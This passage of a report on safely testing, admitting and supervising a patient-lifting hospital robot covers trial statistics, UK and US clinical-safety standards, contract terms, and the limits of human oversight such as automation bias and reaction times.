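The competency assessment would improve on common practice. According to Medical Device Network, the FDA has noted that manufacturers evaluate many AI devices mainly on old data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict behaviour in changing real-world conditions. But the assessment wouldn't fully test a robot, because none of its ten elements concerns force, balance or stopping. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA recognises extra risks when an AI system controls another medical device.

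Lenz thinks the two steps essentially describe verification (checking a device against its specification) and validation (checking that it meets users' needs), which device makers already do. She considers the suggested methods reasonable and expects the hard part to be deciding how many cases to test. The FDA has also asked for advice on how many are needed.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose every stand has the same probability *p* of a harmful fall, and no stand affects another. The chance of no harmful falls in *n* stands is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* stands with no harmful falls, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%, since any higher value would make such a record even less likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound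 is about 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three, which is slightly inaccurate for small samples. If 15 nurses complete a usability test without a dangerous error, the rule gives an upper bound of 20% on the error rate, while the exact figure is 18%. Either way, a test of this size provides very little evidence about rare errors.

The table shows what different clean records would prove about the example robot. The last three columns give the chance that a robot would achieve each record, depending on its true rate of harmful falls.

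| Stands with no harmful fall | Days | 95% upper bound | Faulty robot (10 per 10,000) | No better than staff (2 per 10,000) | Sound robot (1 per 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 1 in 100 | 74% | 94% | 97% |
| 3,000 | 30 | 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 55% | 74% |
| 15,000 | 150 | 1 in 5,000 | Almost never | 5% | 22% |
| 30,000 | 300 | 1 in 10,000 | Almost never | 0.2% | 5% |

A month without a harmful fall is good evidence against the hidden fault. A hospital that began with even odds of a fault could lower its estimate to about 6%, assuming the robot is either sound or faulty in exactly the way described. On falls alone, the hospital should keep lifting by hand only if its estimate is 11% or higher. But the month is poor evidence that the robot is safer than the staff, who would also go a month without a harmful fall more than half the time.

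If a hospital demanded a longer clean record, such as 30,000 stands without a harmful fall, it would reject 95% of sound robots. Even a sound robot should cause about three harmful falls in that many stands.

A larger test that allows some falls makes more sense. If a robot could pass with up to 12 harmful falls in 100,000 stands, a robot no better than the staff would pass about 4% of the time and a sound one about 79%. One hospital would need 1,000 days to run this test. Ten similar hospitals could finish it in 100 days if they used the same software and counted falls the same way. No manufacturer is likely to finish such a test before selling its first robot, so the evidence that the robot is safer than a nurse will mostly have to come from use.

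### Dependent trials and near misses

The rule of three assumes independent trials, and stands in a hospital are not independent. Suppose the 3,000 stands without a drop came from 60 patients who each stood up 50 times. If the robot's failures depend on something fixed about the patient, such as a tremor, the hospital has in effect run only 60 trials. Under the rule, up to one patient in 20 could then be someone the robot would drop.

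A test may also run under the same conditions throughout. A July without failures is weak evidence about January, when blankets hide more patients' feet. Likewise, 10,000 bench lifts of the same dummy mostly test one situation. Adding patients, wards and seasons would help more than adding repetitions, and the team should report how many of each the test included.

Near misses happen more often than injuries, so a team can learn from them sooner. In the example, a sound robot lifts before the patient's feet are flat once in 1,000 stands, and one in 20 of these early lifts injures someone. Early lifts therefore cause 0.5 harmful falls per 10,000 stands, and other errors cause the remaining 0.5. Suppose the hidden fault makes all these errors ten times as common, causing 10 harmful falls per 10,000 stands. A faulty robot would then lift early once in 100 stands, and would have about a 5% chance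 of completing 300 stands without an early lift, compared with 74% for a sound robot. Counting early lifts for three days would distinguish the two robots as well as counting injuries for a month.

Counting near misses is useful only if they are the kind that can lead to the injuries that matter, and if someone notices them. A robot that never lifts too early might still stop halfway and drop someone. The robot's camera can't reliably count early lifts, because the error that causes one also hides it. A pressure mat or a person reviewing video would give a better count. Staff reports would probably give a lower count, especially if nurses expected blame.

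### The first patients

The team can learn how patients behave in the robot's arms only by testing it with patients. Supervisors need a way to catch patients who fall, since pressing a stop button takes too long. The first patients might wear a ceiling harness and have a second nurse beside them. Because the harness prevents the injuries the test is meant to detect, the team should count every catch as a fall. If the harness catches five people in 1,000 stands, the team will record no injuries, but without it those five people would have fallen.

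After any harmful fall, the hospital should stop using the robot until someone has explained what happened. It should not automatically abandon the robot, because even a sound one has a 26% chance of causing at least one harmful fall in 3,000 stands. The trial should end if the team cannot find the cause or finds one that could recur.

It seems right to start with fairly strong patients, who are less likely to be hurt, provided the hospital does not then treat their results as permission to use the robot with everyone. These patients gain the least from the robot, and their results may not apply to frailer people. People who cannot consent, such as some patients with dementia, should not go first. They need a later trial, with extra protection and a representative who can refuse, because otherwise nobody would know whether the robot was safe for them.

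Kernbach and colleagues say that consent to a humanoid in the operating room must cover what the robot will do, how autonomous it is and what risks it poses. A patient using the example robot should be told that software decides when to lift, that she is one of the first people to use it, and that a nurse will help her by hand if she prefers. She should be asked well before she needs the toilet, and she should be able to change her mind each time the robot helps her stand.

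Consent doesn't make a careless trial acceptable. A faulty robot that helped patients stand 3,000 times without a harness would injure about three of them, compared with 0.6 when staff help by hand. Before approving the trial, an ethics committee should see that calculation and the rules for stopping it. The committee should also ask what the earlier tests found, because it is hard to justify putting patients at risk to learn something that tests with a dummy could have shown.

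### Wider release

Once the harness comes off, the hospital can add wards, night shifts and frailer patients one at a time. Adding wards in random order would let it compare those that have the robot with those still waiting for it during the same weeks, so a bad winter or a staff shortage would not distort the result. Wider use can expose the robot to rare kinds of patients and unusual rooms that a small trial would miss. The hospital can still miss harm that nobody connects with the robot, such as pain that begins a day later.

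A stopping rule is also useful here. For example, the hospital might halt the release if it counted four harmful falls within the first 10,000 stands. A sound robot would trigger that rule about 2% of the time and a faulty one about 99%. However, a faulty robot would injure four people before the rule stopped it, which would take about 40 days on average. Near misses should give an earlier warning.

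Kernbach and colleagues propose expanding a humanoid robot's use in stages, based on task. In the first clinical stage, it would clean and prepare operating rooms. In the second, it would do some of the work of scrub and circulating nurses, such as passing instruments. High-risk surgical tasks would stay out of scope until the robot had proved itself in all the earlier stages. This order limits the harm from early mistakes, but success at one task, such as clearing bottles, is only weak evidence that the robot can safely do another, such as handing over a scalpel.

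The weakest part of the proposal is its use of private homes and elder care as a "lower-stakes" place to gather evidence before robots enter operating rooms. A heavy robot that falls on a frail resident can kill her, and a care home at night has fewer people to help than an operating room, though the stakes may be lower for a robot that only talks or fetches a cup. Care homes need their own bench tests, stopping rules and consent.

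Humanoids are still some way from even the first clinical stage. Zhang and colleagues' robot needs more work in the mock room before it is used in a hospital. It failed to put a single bottle in the bin in 6 of 20 trials, in a room without people, and the researchers say it can currently handle only fairly large objects.

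## Decide whether to admit the robot to the hospital

Permission to sell a robot covers its design and intended use but not the ward where a hospital plans to put it. The study protocol *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* treats a clinical safety case as an argument about one setting. A regulator can't make that argument for hundreds of hospitals it has never visited.

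A robot that works exactly as claimed can still help more on some wards than on others. The example robot should cause 1 harmful fall per 10,000 stands, compared with an average of 2 when staff help by hand. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that wards 4 and 5 each account for half of the stands. The rate by hand is 3 on ward 4, where patients are frail and staff are rushed, and 1 on ward 5, where physiotherapists do most of the lifting. The robot would then prevent two harmful falls per 10,000 stands on ward 4 and none on ward 5.

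### Name the people who decide

One senior manager should be accountable for the decision. This manager needs the authority to refuse the robot, pay for the staff it requires and stop its use later. Preferably, the manager isn't the person who wanted to buy it. A clinical safety lead, who knows how patients on the ward stand up and fall, should examine the evidence with an engineer who understands motors and brakes.

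*AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), a white paper from Duke University's health policy institute, Duke-Margolis, recommends that a deployment team prepare the case for a tool and a governance team review it. The deployment team should include one person who knows the clinical work and another who knows the technology, and the two teams should share as few members as possible. The paper found that clear accountability for individual tools is often missing. It recommends that the hospital also name the individuals who will check monitoring results, manage new versions and make the final decisions on safety. These arrangements seem sensible, but the paper draws on a workshop and interviews and doesn't test whether they prevent harm.

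### Get the hazard log and the test results

The hospital should ask for the manufacturer's hazard log, which lists each hazard with its controls and remaining risk. It also needs the safety case, the results of every trial, and the version of the software that the manufacturer tested.

The hospital will have to carry out some of the controls in the log itself. For the example robot, these include keeping a nurse within reach, charging the backup battery and checking that nobody has knocked the camera. The safety lead should find out who on the ward will do each job. If nobody can do a job, the hospital has to treat the risk it was meant to reduce as uncontrolled, however low the manufacturer's estimate is.

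A manufacturer may refuse to share the log. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*, advice for health and care organisations in England, explains that manufacturers own their ISO 14971 files and need not show them to a hospital. They must disclose only the residual risks, in the manual, instructions or labelling. NHS standards for health IT give hospitals a stronger right, but it probably doesn't cover the example robot.

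### DCB0129 and DCB0160

Two standards set out how organisations in England should manage clinical risk in health IT. DCB0129 is for manufacturers, and DCB0160 is for the hospitals, general practices and social care providers that deploy their products. Both standards date from 2009, and the current versions are from 2018.

Under each standard, the organisation keeps a hazard log and summarises its argument in a clinical safety case report. A manufacturer can give the same report to every customer, but each hospital has to write its own for its deployment. A clinical safety officer, who must be a registered health or care professional, reviews the risks and signs off the system before use. According to NHS Digital's *Applicability of DCB 0129 and DCB 0160*, DCB0160 also requires hospitals to make sure that any system they buy complies with DCB0129 at the time of purchase.

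Neither standard applies to software built into a physical medical device. NHS Digital's *Step by step guidance* cites dosing software inside an infusion pump, and the example robot's lifting software looks much the same. NHS Digital, now part of NHS England, also excludes such software from its recommendation to adopt the standards voluntarily. Device law covers the manufacturer's work, but a hospital admitting a lifting robot has no equivalent of DCB0160 to follow.

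If nurses selected patients for the robot in an app within the electronic patient record, the standards would probably still apply to the app. They wouldn't apply to the software that controls when the robot lifts, which is the part that could make it drop someone. A hospital would do well to follow DCB0160 for the whole robot anyway. It should also assess risks to staff, such as a crushed hand, because the DCB standards cover only risks to patients.

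NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health and care bodies must still "have regard to" the standards, which means they must take them into account and need a good reason to depart from them. This duty is somewhat weaker than NHS guidance suggests when it describes the standards as mandatory, as it often does. Parliament has since created a duty to comply with information standards, in force from July 2025, and extended it to IT suppliers in February 2026. Those powers are likely to apply to future versions of the two standards.

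Digital Health's *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* (2024) reported that NHS England had launched a review of DCB0129 and DCB0160 in December 2024, partly because of AI. In 11 focus groups in 2025, participants wanted to keep the requirements mandatory, match them to risk and fill gaps on AI. A public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The 2018 versions remain in force until NHS England has analysed the responses and revised the standards.

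NHS England consulted on whether the standards should apply to medical devices. At least DCB0160 should apply to robots. Extending DCB0129 to them would repeat some of the work under ISO 14971, but it would give hospitals the right to see a safety case. NHS England also asked whether experienced people who are not registered professionals could become safety officers. A clinical engineer might be a good safety officer for a machine that lifts patients, provided a clinician also signs.

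Better standards will achieve little if hospitals don't follow them. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England in early 2025. Of these, 204 replied and 147 supplied enough data to calculate compliance. In the median NHS trust, 24.5% of digital tools had safety case reports under both standards. About 70% of all the tools with data had neither report.

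Trusts reported between 3 and 1,115 tools each, which suggests that some don't know which tools they have. No central body monitors compliance. The study did not single out robots, and a missing report doesn't prove that a tool is dangerous. A hospital could start by listing its robots, with the software version and a responsible person for each.

### Compare the ward with the intended use

The safety lead should compare the ward with each phrase of the intended use, preferably by watching patients and staff rather than reading policies. For the example robot, the lead should watch a few dozen stands at different hours and record how much weight each patient could bear, what covered their feet and where the nurse was. If a third of the patients can't bear any weight, the robot is unsuitable for that third.

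The hospital should also check the layout, because beds may be too close together for the arms to swing clear, and a sloping floor could shift the robot during a lift. It needs to know what happens if the wireless connection drops when a patient is half-standing. The robot should be able to finish or safely stop a lift without the network. NHS Digital suggests that hospitals consider ISO/IEC 80001-1, a standard for managing risk before, during and after connecting health IT to a network. If the robot takes the patient's weight from the electronic record, someone should enter a wrong weight to test whether the robot detects the error.

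A hospital can easily overestimate how often trained staff will be available. Suppose three nurses work each shift on ward 4 and 60% of the ward's nurses have trained on the robot. If shifts are assigned without regard to training, 0.4³ = 6.4% of them, or about one in 16, will have no trained nurse. Training 90% of the nurses would cut this to one shift in 1,000, but it would be cheaper to schedule a trained nurse for every shift. Even then, one nurse can't be within reach of two patients who want to get up at the same time.

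Joyce and colleagues also want hospitals to validate a tool locally, ideally with their own patients and in the workflow they plan to use, but accept that this isn't always possible. For the example robot, the hospital can first run the perception software in shadow mode and then allow closely supervised lifts.

### Commission the robot and train the staff

The hospital commissions each robot by installing it and testing it where it will work. Engineers should repeat the main bench tests at every type of bed on the ward and disconnect the network during a lift. They should also nudge the camera out of place, because the safety case depends on the camera staying where the installer put it.

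Commissioning mainly finds installation faults, such as a loose bolt or a badly aimed camera. A few dozen lifts without a fault can't show that the software is safe.

Credentialing means the hospital formally confirms that a named person is competent to do a particular task. Joyce and colleagues suggest it for high-risk clinical tools. A manufacturer's training certificate may show little more than attendance, so someone from the hospital should watch the nurse do the task. For the example robot, the nurse could practise with a colleague in a ceiling harness. She should refuse to start when a foot is caught in a blanket, deal with a lift that stops halfway, and finish helping the person up by hand.

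The credential should name the robot and lapse after a few months without use. If the robot unlocks only when a credentialed nurse scans her badge, the ward doesn't have to rely on staff remembering the rule when they're busy. Agency nurses would need a credential too, or have to help patients by hand. A surgeon's credential should also name the operations it covers, because skill with a robot in one operation doesn't establish skill in another.

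### Put the hospital's rights in the contract

Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to choose suppliers that are open about known risks, and to require them to highlight any new version that could affect patient safety. But suppliers may become less cooperative after the sale, most likely when someone has been injured. A hospital has the most bargaining power before it signs, so it should get specific terms into the contract then. The times in the table are suggestions for the example robot.

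| Term | What the manufacturer agrees to | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Supply the hazard log, the safety case and all trial results, and keep them up to date | The hospital sees only the residual risks in the manual |
| Access to logs | Provide sensor data, commands and the software version for any lift within 24 hours, in a format the hospital can read | Only the manufacturer can tell whether the robot lifted too early |
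| Notice of changes | Give 30 days' notice of changes to the software or to any outside model it uses, and let the hospital test them first | The robot on the ward no longer matches the one in the safety case |
| Incident cooperation | Preserve the data, send an engineer within a day and disclose similar events at other hospitals | Each hospital treats its first fall as a freak event |
| Right to suspend use | Let the hospital stop at once, without proving a fault, and charge no rent meanwhile | The hospital pays for an idle robot and is tempted to restart it early |

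An urgent safety fix shouldn't wait 30 days, so the contract needs an exception for it. The hospital also needs a remedy if the manufacturer breaks these terms, such as withholding payment or returning the robot for a refund. A small hospital may not get all of this from a large manufacturer. It should probably give up a discount before access to the logs or the right to suspend use.

The right to suspend the robot is useful only if the ward can manage without it. Joyce and colleagues recommend preparing a substitute workflow before a tool goes into use. Here that means keeping hoists on the ward and enough staff who still know how to lift patients by hand.

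### What US hospitals do

US hospitals have no national equivalent of DCB0160. The Joint Commission, which accredits most of them, worked with the Coalition for Health AI, a group that includes health systems and technology companies, to publish voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI in 2025. It covers governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, safety reporting, risk and bias, and training. According to Joyce and colleagues, the safety events it covers include unsafe recommendations, near misses and declining performance. The same principles apply to a robot, but a hospital would have to add the tests of force, balance and stopping.

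At Bryan Health, a health system described in the Duke-Margolis paper, a central group decides whether a proposed AI tool needs a full review. Five specialist groups, covering clinical care, IT and security, law, quality and data, have each written a 12-question assessment, and the central group combines the findings into one risk profile. For a lifting robot, the hospital would need a sixth set of questions about machinery and handling patients. Sorting tools by risk first makes sense because 60 questions would be too many for scheduling software. The American Heart Association's *Pragmatic Approaches to the Evaluation and Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2025) also recommends checks in proportion to risk.

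The Duke-Margolis paper found that there were no widely adopted practices for keeping patients safe when hospitals use clinical AI, and that many health systems lacked the expertise to anticipate the risks. It also raises the concern that patients often can't see the AI and so can't report it. Patients can easily see a lifting robot, but a patient who falls may not know that software controlled the timing of the lift.

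The best figures on local testing are about software that predicts outcomes such as readmission, so they don't directly measure how hospitals test robots. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) used a survey of US hospitals from April to September 2024, with a response rate of 51%. The results below come from 1,587 hospitals that used predictive AI.

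| Check | Done for at least some models | Done for all or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Monitoring or evaluation after introduction | 79% | 58% |

The share that checked all or most of their models for bias had risen from 44% a year earlier. *Hospitals fall short evaluating AI biases, study suggests*, in Becker's Hospital Review, also reports 44%, from a separate analysis of 2023 survey data from 2,425 hospitals. That figure probably also refers to hospitals that checked all or most of their models, since 73% of hospitals had tested at least some models for bias that year.

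These figures are probably optimistic because hospitals reported on themselves, usually through the chief information officer, and about half didn't respond. "Evaluated" could mean anything from a careful local trial to a quick look at a spreadsheet. In the 2024 survey, 74% of hospitals said that several people or groups were accountable for evaluation. Several reviewers can catch more mistakes, but one of them still needs the authority to refuse approval.

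### Small hospitals and care homes

Smaller hospitals are less likely to have the people for this work. Chang and colleagues found that 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 86% of those in larger systems, and that the independent hospitals that did use it were less likely to evaluate it locally. A small hospital that buys one robot faces the same hazards as a hospital that buys 20.

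Sites could save time by sharing part of the assessment. A regional team could review the manufacturer's evidence, test one robot on the bench and negotiate the contract, while each site checked its own patients, rooms and staff. Suppose the shared work takes 80 hours and the local work takes 15 hours per site. Twenty sites working separately would need 20 × 95 = 1,900 hours, but together they would need 80 + 20 × 15 = 380. However, a mistake in the shared work would affect all 20 sites, so the team should publish its assumptions and each site should keep the right to refuse the robot.

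Joyce and colleagues describe learning networks that already share experience with clinical AI. They also describe a radiology registry that collects results from many organisations, and these pooled results can reveal trends sooner than any one organisation's data. A registry for patient-handling robots could reveal trends in rare falls in the same way. In England, the consultation on the DCB standards included questions about how to help small organisations and how to handle technology that many sites use.

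A care home can sometimes reach a decision without an engineer. Its residents aren't inpatients, and many homes have no nurse on duty, so a home should refuse the example robot unless the manufacturer obtains evidence for a different intended use. HTN's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria refreshed to create simpler, more trusted pathway* (2026) reports commitments in England to set standards for technology in social care, which may give homes more help. The assessment criteria focus on software, so they are a poor guide to a robot.

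### Hospitals that build their own robots

A hospital that builds a robot for its own patients takes on the manufacturer's work as well as its own. In the EU, it can use an in-house device without the usual certificate only if the device meets the general safety requirements and the hospital has a suitable quality management system and justifies why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. It can't make the device on an industrial scale or transfer it to another organisation.

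The rules in England are less clear. NHS Digital applies the DCB standards to digital products that a health institution makes and uses itself, because device regulations for marketed products don't cover them. But it excludes software inside physical devices, so neither set of rules might cover a home-made lifting robot. IPEM's *Advice note on software in a medical context* (2024), from the professional body for medical physicists and clinical engineers, advises that best practice based on the EU regulation also applies to software a hospital makes for itself. A hospital should do the same for a robot it makes. In the United States, where half of the hospitals using predictive AI had developed some of it themselves, Joyce and colleagues want policymakers to clarify how the rules apply to such tools.

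*Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital “In-House” Medical Device Development and Implementation* (Schönfelder et al., 2026) proposes a framework for building AI-enabled medical devices in European hospitals. It would involve managers, clinicians, employee representatives, developers and regulatory specialists from the start, which should produce a tool that fits the hospital's work better than one designed elsewhere. But the framework came out of workshops and rounds of comment, and agreement among colleagues who have spent two years building a robot doesn't prove that it is safe. The hospital still needs outsiders to argue against the safety case.

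A hospital can also become a manufacturer unintentionally. If it retrained the example robot's software on its own patients' data, it might take on legal responsibility for the altered device, and the original manufacturer's evidence would no longer describe that device.

### The decision for the example robot

Suppose the hospital has installed the pressure mat and completed 3,000 closely supervised stands on ward 4 without a harmful fall or a catch by the harness. That record lowers the hospital's estimate of the probability of a hidden fault from 50% to about 6%. The robot's expected rate is then 1 + 9 × 0.06 = 1.54 harmful falls per 10,000 stands.

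| Ward | By hand | Robot, expected | Change per year (18,250 stands) | Highest acceptable chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 per 10,000 | 1.54 per 10,000 | 2.7 fewer falls | 22% |
| 5 | 1 per 10,000 | 1.54 per 10,000 | 1 more fall | 0% |

The robot would seem worth using on both wards if the hospital relied on its average figures, but each ward's own figures support using it only on ward 4. However, the hospital needs several years of records to be confident that the wards differ. One year's records might show five harmful falls on ward 4 and two on ward 5, but if the wards were equally risky, at least five of the seven falls would still happen on ward 4 about 23% of the time.

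If longer records confirm the difference, the executive should refuse the robot for ward 5 and admit it to ward 4 with limits. The written decision would name the evidence, the safety lead and the executive, and set these conditions:

- Staff use the robot only between 7 am and 9 pm, for adults who can bear part of their own weight. Patients with a tremor continue to get help by hand until the hospital knows how often the robot drops them.
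- A credentialed nurse stays within reach throughout. On a shift without one, the robot stays locked.
- The robot can't lift if the pressure mat is missing or faulty.
- The permission covers one software version. The safety lead reviews any new version before staff use it with patients.
- The ward keeps a hoist ready, and staff regularly practise helping patients by hand.
- The manufacturer signs the terms on evidence, logs, changes, incidents and suspension.
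- The permission lapses after 90 days unless the executive renews it. A harmful fall suspends it at once.

The hospital should refuse the robot on ward 4 as well if the manufacturer won't disclose all its trials. The 6% estimate started from a 50% chance of a fault, and withheld results are a reason to start higher. If the hospital had started at 90%, the same 3,000 stands would have lowered the chance only to about 38%, well above ward 4's limit.

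## Supervise the robot in use

The hospital allowed the example robot onto ward 4 on condition that a credentialed nurse stays within reach, so what she can realistically do from there matters. "Human oversight" can mean anything from steering every movement to reading a log the next morning, and no single form deals with every hazard.

### Four forms of oversight

| Form | What the person does | Hazards it can handle | Hazards it misses |
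|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous control | Directs every movement, as a da Vinci surgeon does | Those the person can see or feel developing | Faults the display hides; the person's own slips |
| Approval of each action | Checks the patient or the plan, then lets the robot proceed | Those visible beforehand, such as a foot caught in a blanket | Anything that changes after approval, such as a faint |
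| Supervision with power to stop | Watches and interrupts | Slow and visible ones, such as a patient getting tired | Fast ones, such as a fall; invisible ones, such as a knocked bone marker |
| Later review | Studies logs, video and outcomes | Patterns across many patients | The injury that has already happened |

The example robot needs the last three. The nurse approves each lift and then supervises it, and the safety lead reviews the records. Patients may expect more than this. In the interviews for *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, every participant expected the surgeon to be physically present even if the robot operated. But a surgeon who is present may be approving each step, watching for problems or not paying attention.

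Either the person or the robot also has to decide when the person should take control. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes both options. If the person decides, she has to watch constantly and predict what the robot will do next. If the robot requests help, it needs an estimate of its own uncertainty. The stitching robot in *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) gets this estimate from a group of models and returns control to the surgeon in unfamiliar situations. That suits stitching, because a needle can usually wait while the surgeon takes over, but a patient who is halfway to standing can't wait. The robot also won't request help if its software is confident but wrong.

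### The FDA's list of risks

In her August 2026 presentation, Agler listed six risks that autonomy can introduce. One is harm to the patient, such as uncontrolled bleeding or the wrong dose of a drug. The other five can each lead to harm or cancel the device's benefit:

- Errors happen too fast to interrupt, so the power to stop is useless.
- Clinicians defer to the machine over their own judgement even when it is wrong. This is automation bias, and it weakens approval.
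- Users lose track of the device or the patient, and are then badly placed to take over.
- The machine fails to adapt to changing conditions, unusual anatomy or an unexpected state of the patient. A person can help a lot here if she notices in time.
- Users distrust the machine and reject it, so patients lose the benefit.

Efforts to reduce automation bias can make staff more likely to reject the robot. If the hospital warns nurses about the robot's mistakes too often, they may go back to lifting by hand, which is probably more dangerous on ward 4.

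Agler suggests only tests and studies as mitigations. A test can show that nurses defer to the robot, but reducing the risk requires changing the robot or the way the ward works.

### How people respond to wrong advice

Agler calls automation bias well documented across healthcare AI. In the critical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) more cautiously treats the evidence as early signals from small or artificial studies.

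In the clearest experiment in his review, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead even experts, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in a clinic, because products in clinical use are wrong far less often and no patient depended on the answers.

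A missing warning can mislead people too. Ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. This is closer to the nurse's situation, since a robot that has misjudged a patient may give no warning.

Training doesn't fully solve the problem. Sánchez also describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. Those who received deliberately wrong advice on three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

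A plausible justification can make wrong advice harder to resist. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 82.6% of questions correctly with a language model and 70.8% without one. But when wrong advice came with a citation that supported it, the rate at which they resisted it fell from 92% to 35%. On a robot, a green "ready" light might have the same effect. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a paper on software that labels anatomy during gallbladder surgery, advises designers to avoid "green-light language" that implies permission to cut.

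Estimates of the bias vary a lot. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found it in about 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make it more frequent there but seemed to make it more severe. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mainly of nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations even though they trusted them less on average.

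The evidence from surgery is less clear. In the randomised study *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, surgeons watched videos of real operations with or without an AI overlay. Surgeons with a specialist certificate had a recognition rate of 70.4% with the overlay and 84.6% without it, but this difference was not statistically significant, and the suggestion that overlays distract experts is speculative. Uncertified surgeons did better with the overlay.

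None of these experiments involved a robot holding a patient. A nurse can't replay a lift the way a radiologist can look at an image again, so the bias is probably at least as harmful on the ward. One simple precaution is to have the nurse record whether the patient is ready before the screen shows the robot's judgement.

### How long it takes to step in

Much of the research on taking over from a machine concerns partly self-driving cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* cites an analysis of 520 takeover cases in which mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and averaged 2.72 seconds. In the road tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars signaled the driver to take over only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving the lane. Takeover times are usually measured from the car's warning.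 If a robot gives no warning, the nurse supervising it must first notice the problem.

Experienced operators may step in later than novices. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices reacted to obvious cues, such as a robot stuck near a wall, while more experienced operators waited until closer to the point of failure to give the robot a chance to recover. Waiting avoids needless stops when a mobile robot gets stuck, but it could be disastrous when a robot is holding a patient.

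In surgery, taking over can mean detaching the robot from the patient, which surgeons call undocking. *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery* (Hübler, Hensel and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18 simulated cardiac arrests practised by six teams at a German hospital. In the first round, the teams took an average of 18.5 seconds to start undocking and 58.2 seconds to begin chest compressions. The researchers then debriefed the teams and gave them a flowchart. In an unannounced third round three to five months later, the averages fell to 7.2 and 31.8 seconds.

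Undocking took about 30 seconds in every round, so the teams saved time mostly by starting sooner and coordinating better. Repetition may explain some of the gain. Teams properly announced the emergency in 33% of runs at first and 83% later, which suggests that people need to practise even the obvious steps.

No standard protocol for emergency undocking is in wide use, according to *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery* (Ryan, Shakir and Francis, 2026). In *Perceived learning curve of the nursing team using the da vinci XI*, seven of 25 nursing staff at a Brazilian hospital had encountered such an emergency, mainly because of power failures and unstable systems.

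### What a supervisor cannot stop

Suppose one of the example robot's arms swings the wrong way at 0.25 metres per second, and the nurse takes 1.5 seconds to react and press the stop button. That is faster than the average in the car studies. The arm travels 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 metres before the button has any effect.

The arm then has to brake. The robot in *Safe physical HRI* (2019) took 0.1 seconds to react to a stop signal and 0.43 seconds to come to rest. With the same times, the example arm would move another 0.025 metres at full speed and about 0.054 metres while slowing down steadily. Including the distance travelled before the stop signal, the total would be 0.454 metres. An automatic stop that triggered immediately would cut this to about 0.08 metres.

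A person can be the main protection only if they can notice the problem, react and stop the robot before it causes injury. Slowing the robot helps, but often not enough. If noticing, reacting and stopping take 1.5 seconds, the arm would have to move at 0.013 metres per second to travel only 2 centimetres in that time. At that speed, a 40-centimetre swing would take 30 seconds.

Standards for industrial robots allow four ways of working beside people, according to *Predictive fatigue-aware human-robot collaboration*: a monitored stop, guiding the robot by hand, keeping a distance that depends on speed, and limiting power and force. Keeping a distance suits a delivery cart. *Safe physical HRI* assumes that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, and so covers 0.85 metres while the robot reacts and stops. A cart with the same reaction and stopping times would have to detect the person from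 more than 0.85 metres away. But distance can't protect a patient whom the robot is already holding. The standards also treat the operator's ability as constant, although a nurse probably reacts more slowly at the end of a 12-hour shift.

| Hazard | Main protection | What a person adds |
|---|---|---|
| An arm presses on the patient's ribs | Force limit that doesn't depend on learned software | Notices pain or breathlessness |
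| An arm or cart moves towards someone | Speed limit plus automatic stop | Keeps people clear |
| The patient's legs give way | A sling or arms that go on holding her when the motors stop | Judges beforehand whether she is fit to stand |
| A foot isn't flat before the lift | Pressure mat that blocks the motor | Checks the feet before approving |
| A knee robot's estimate of the bone shifts unnoticed | Independent check of a landmark just before the cut | The surgeon makes the check |

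### An operating plan for ward 4

Anyone should be able to stop the robot, including the patient, a visitor or a cleaner, and nobody should have to justify stopping it. Fewer people should be able to restart it. A credentialed nurse can do so after an ordinary stop, but only the safety lead should restart it after an unexplained movement.

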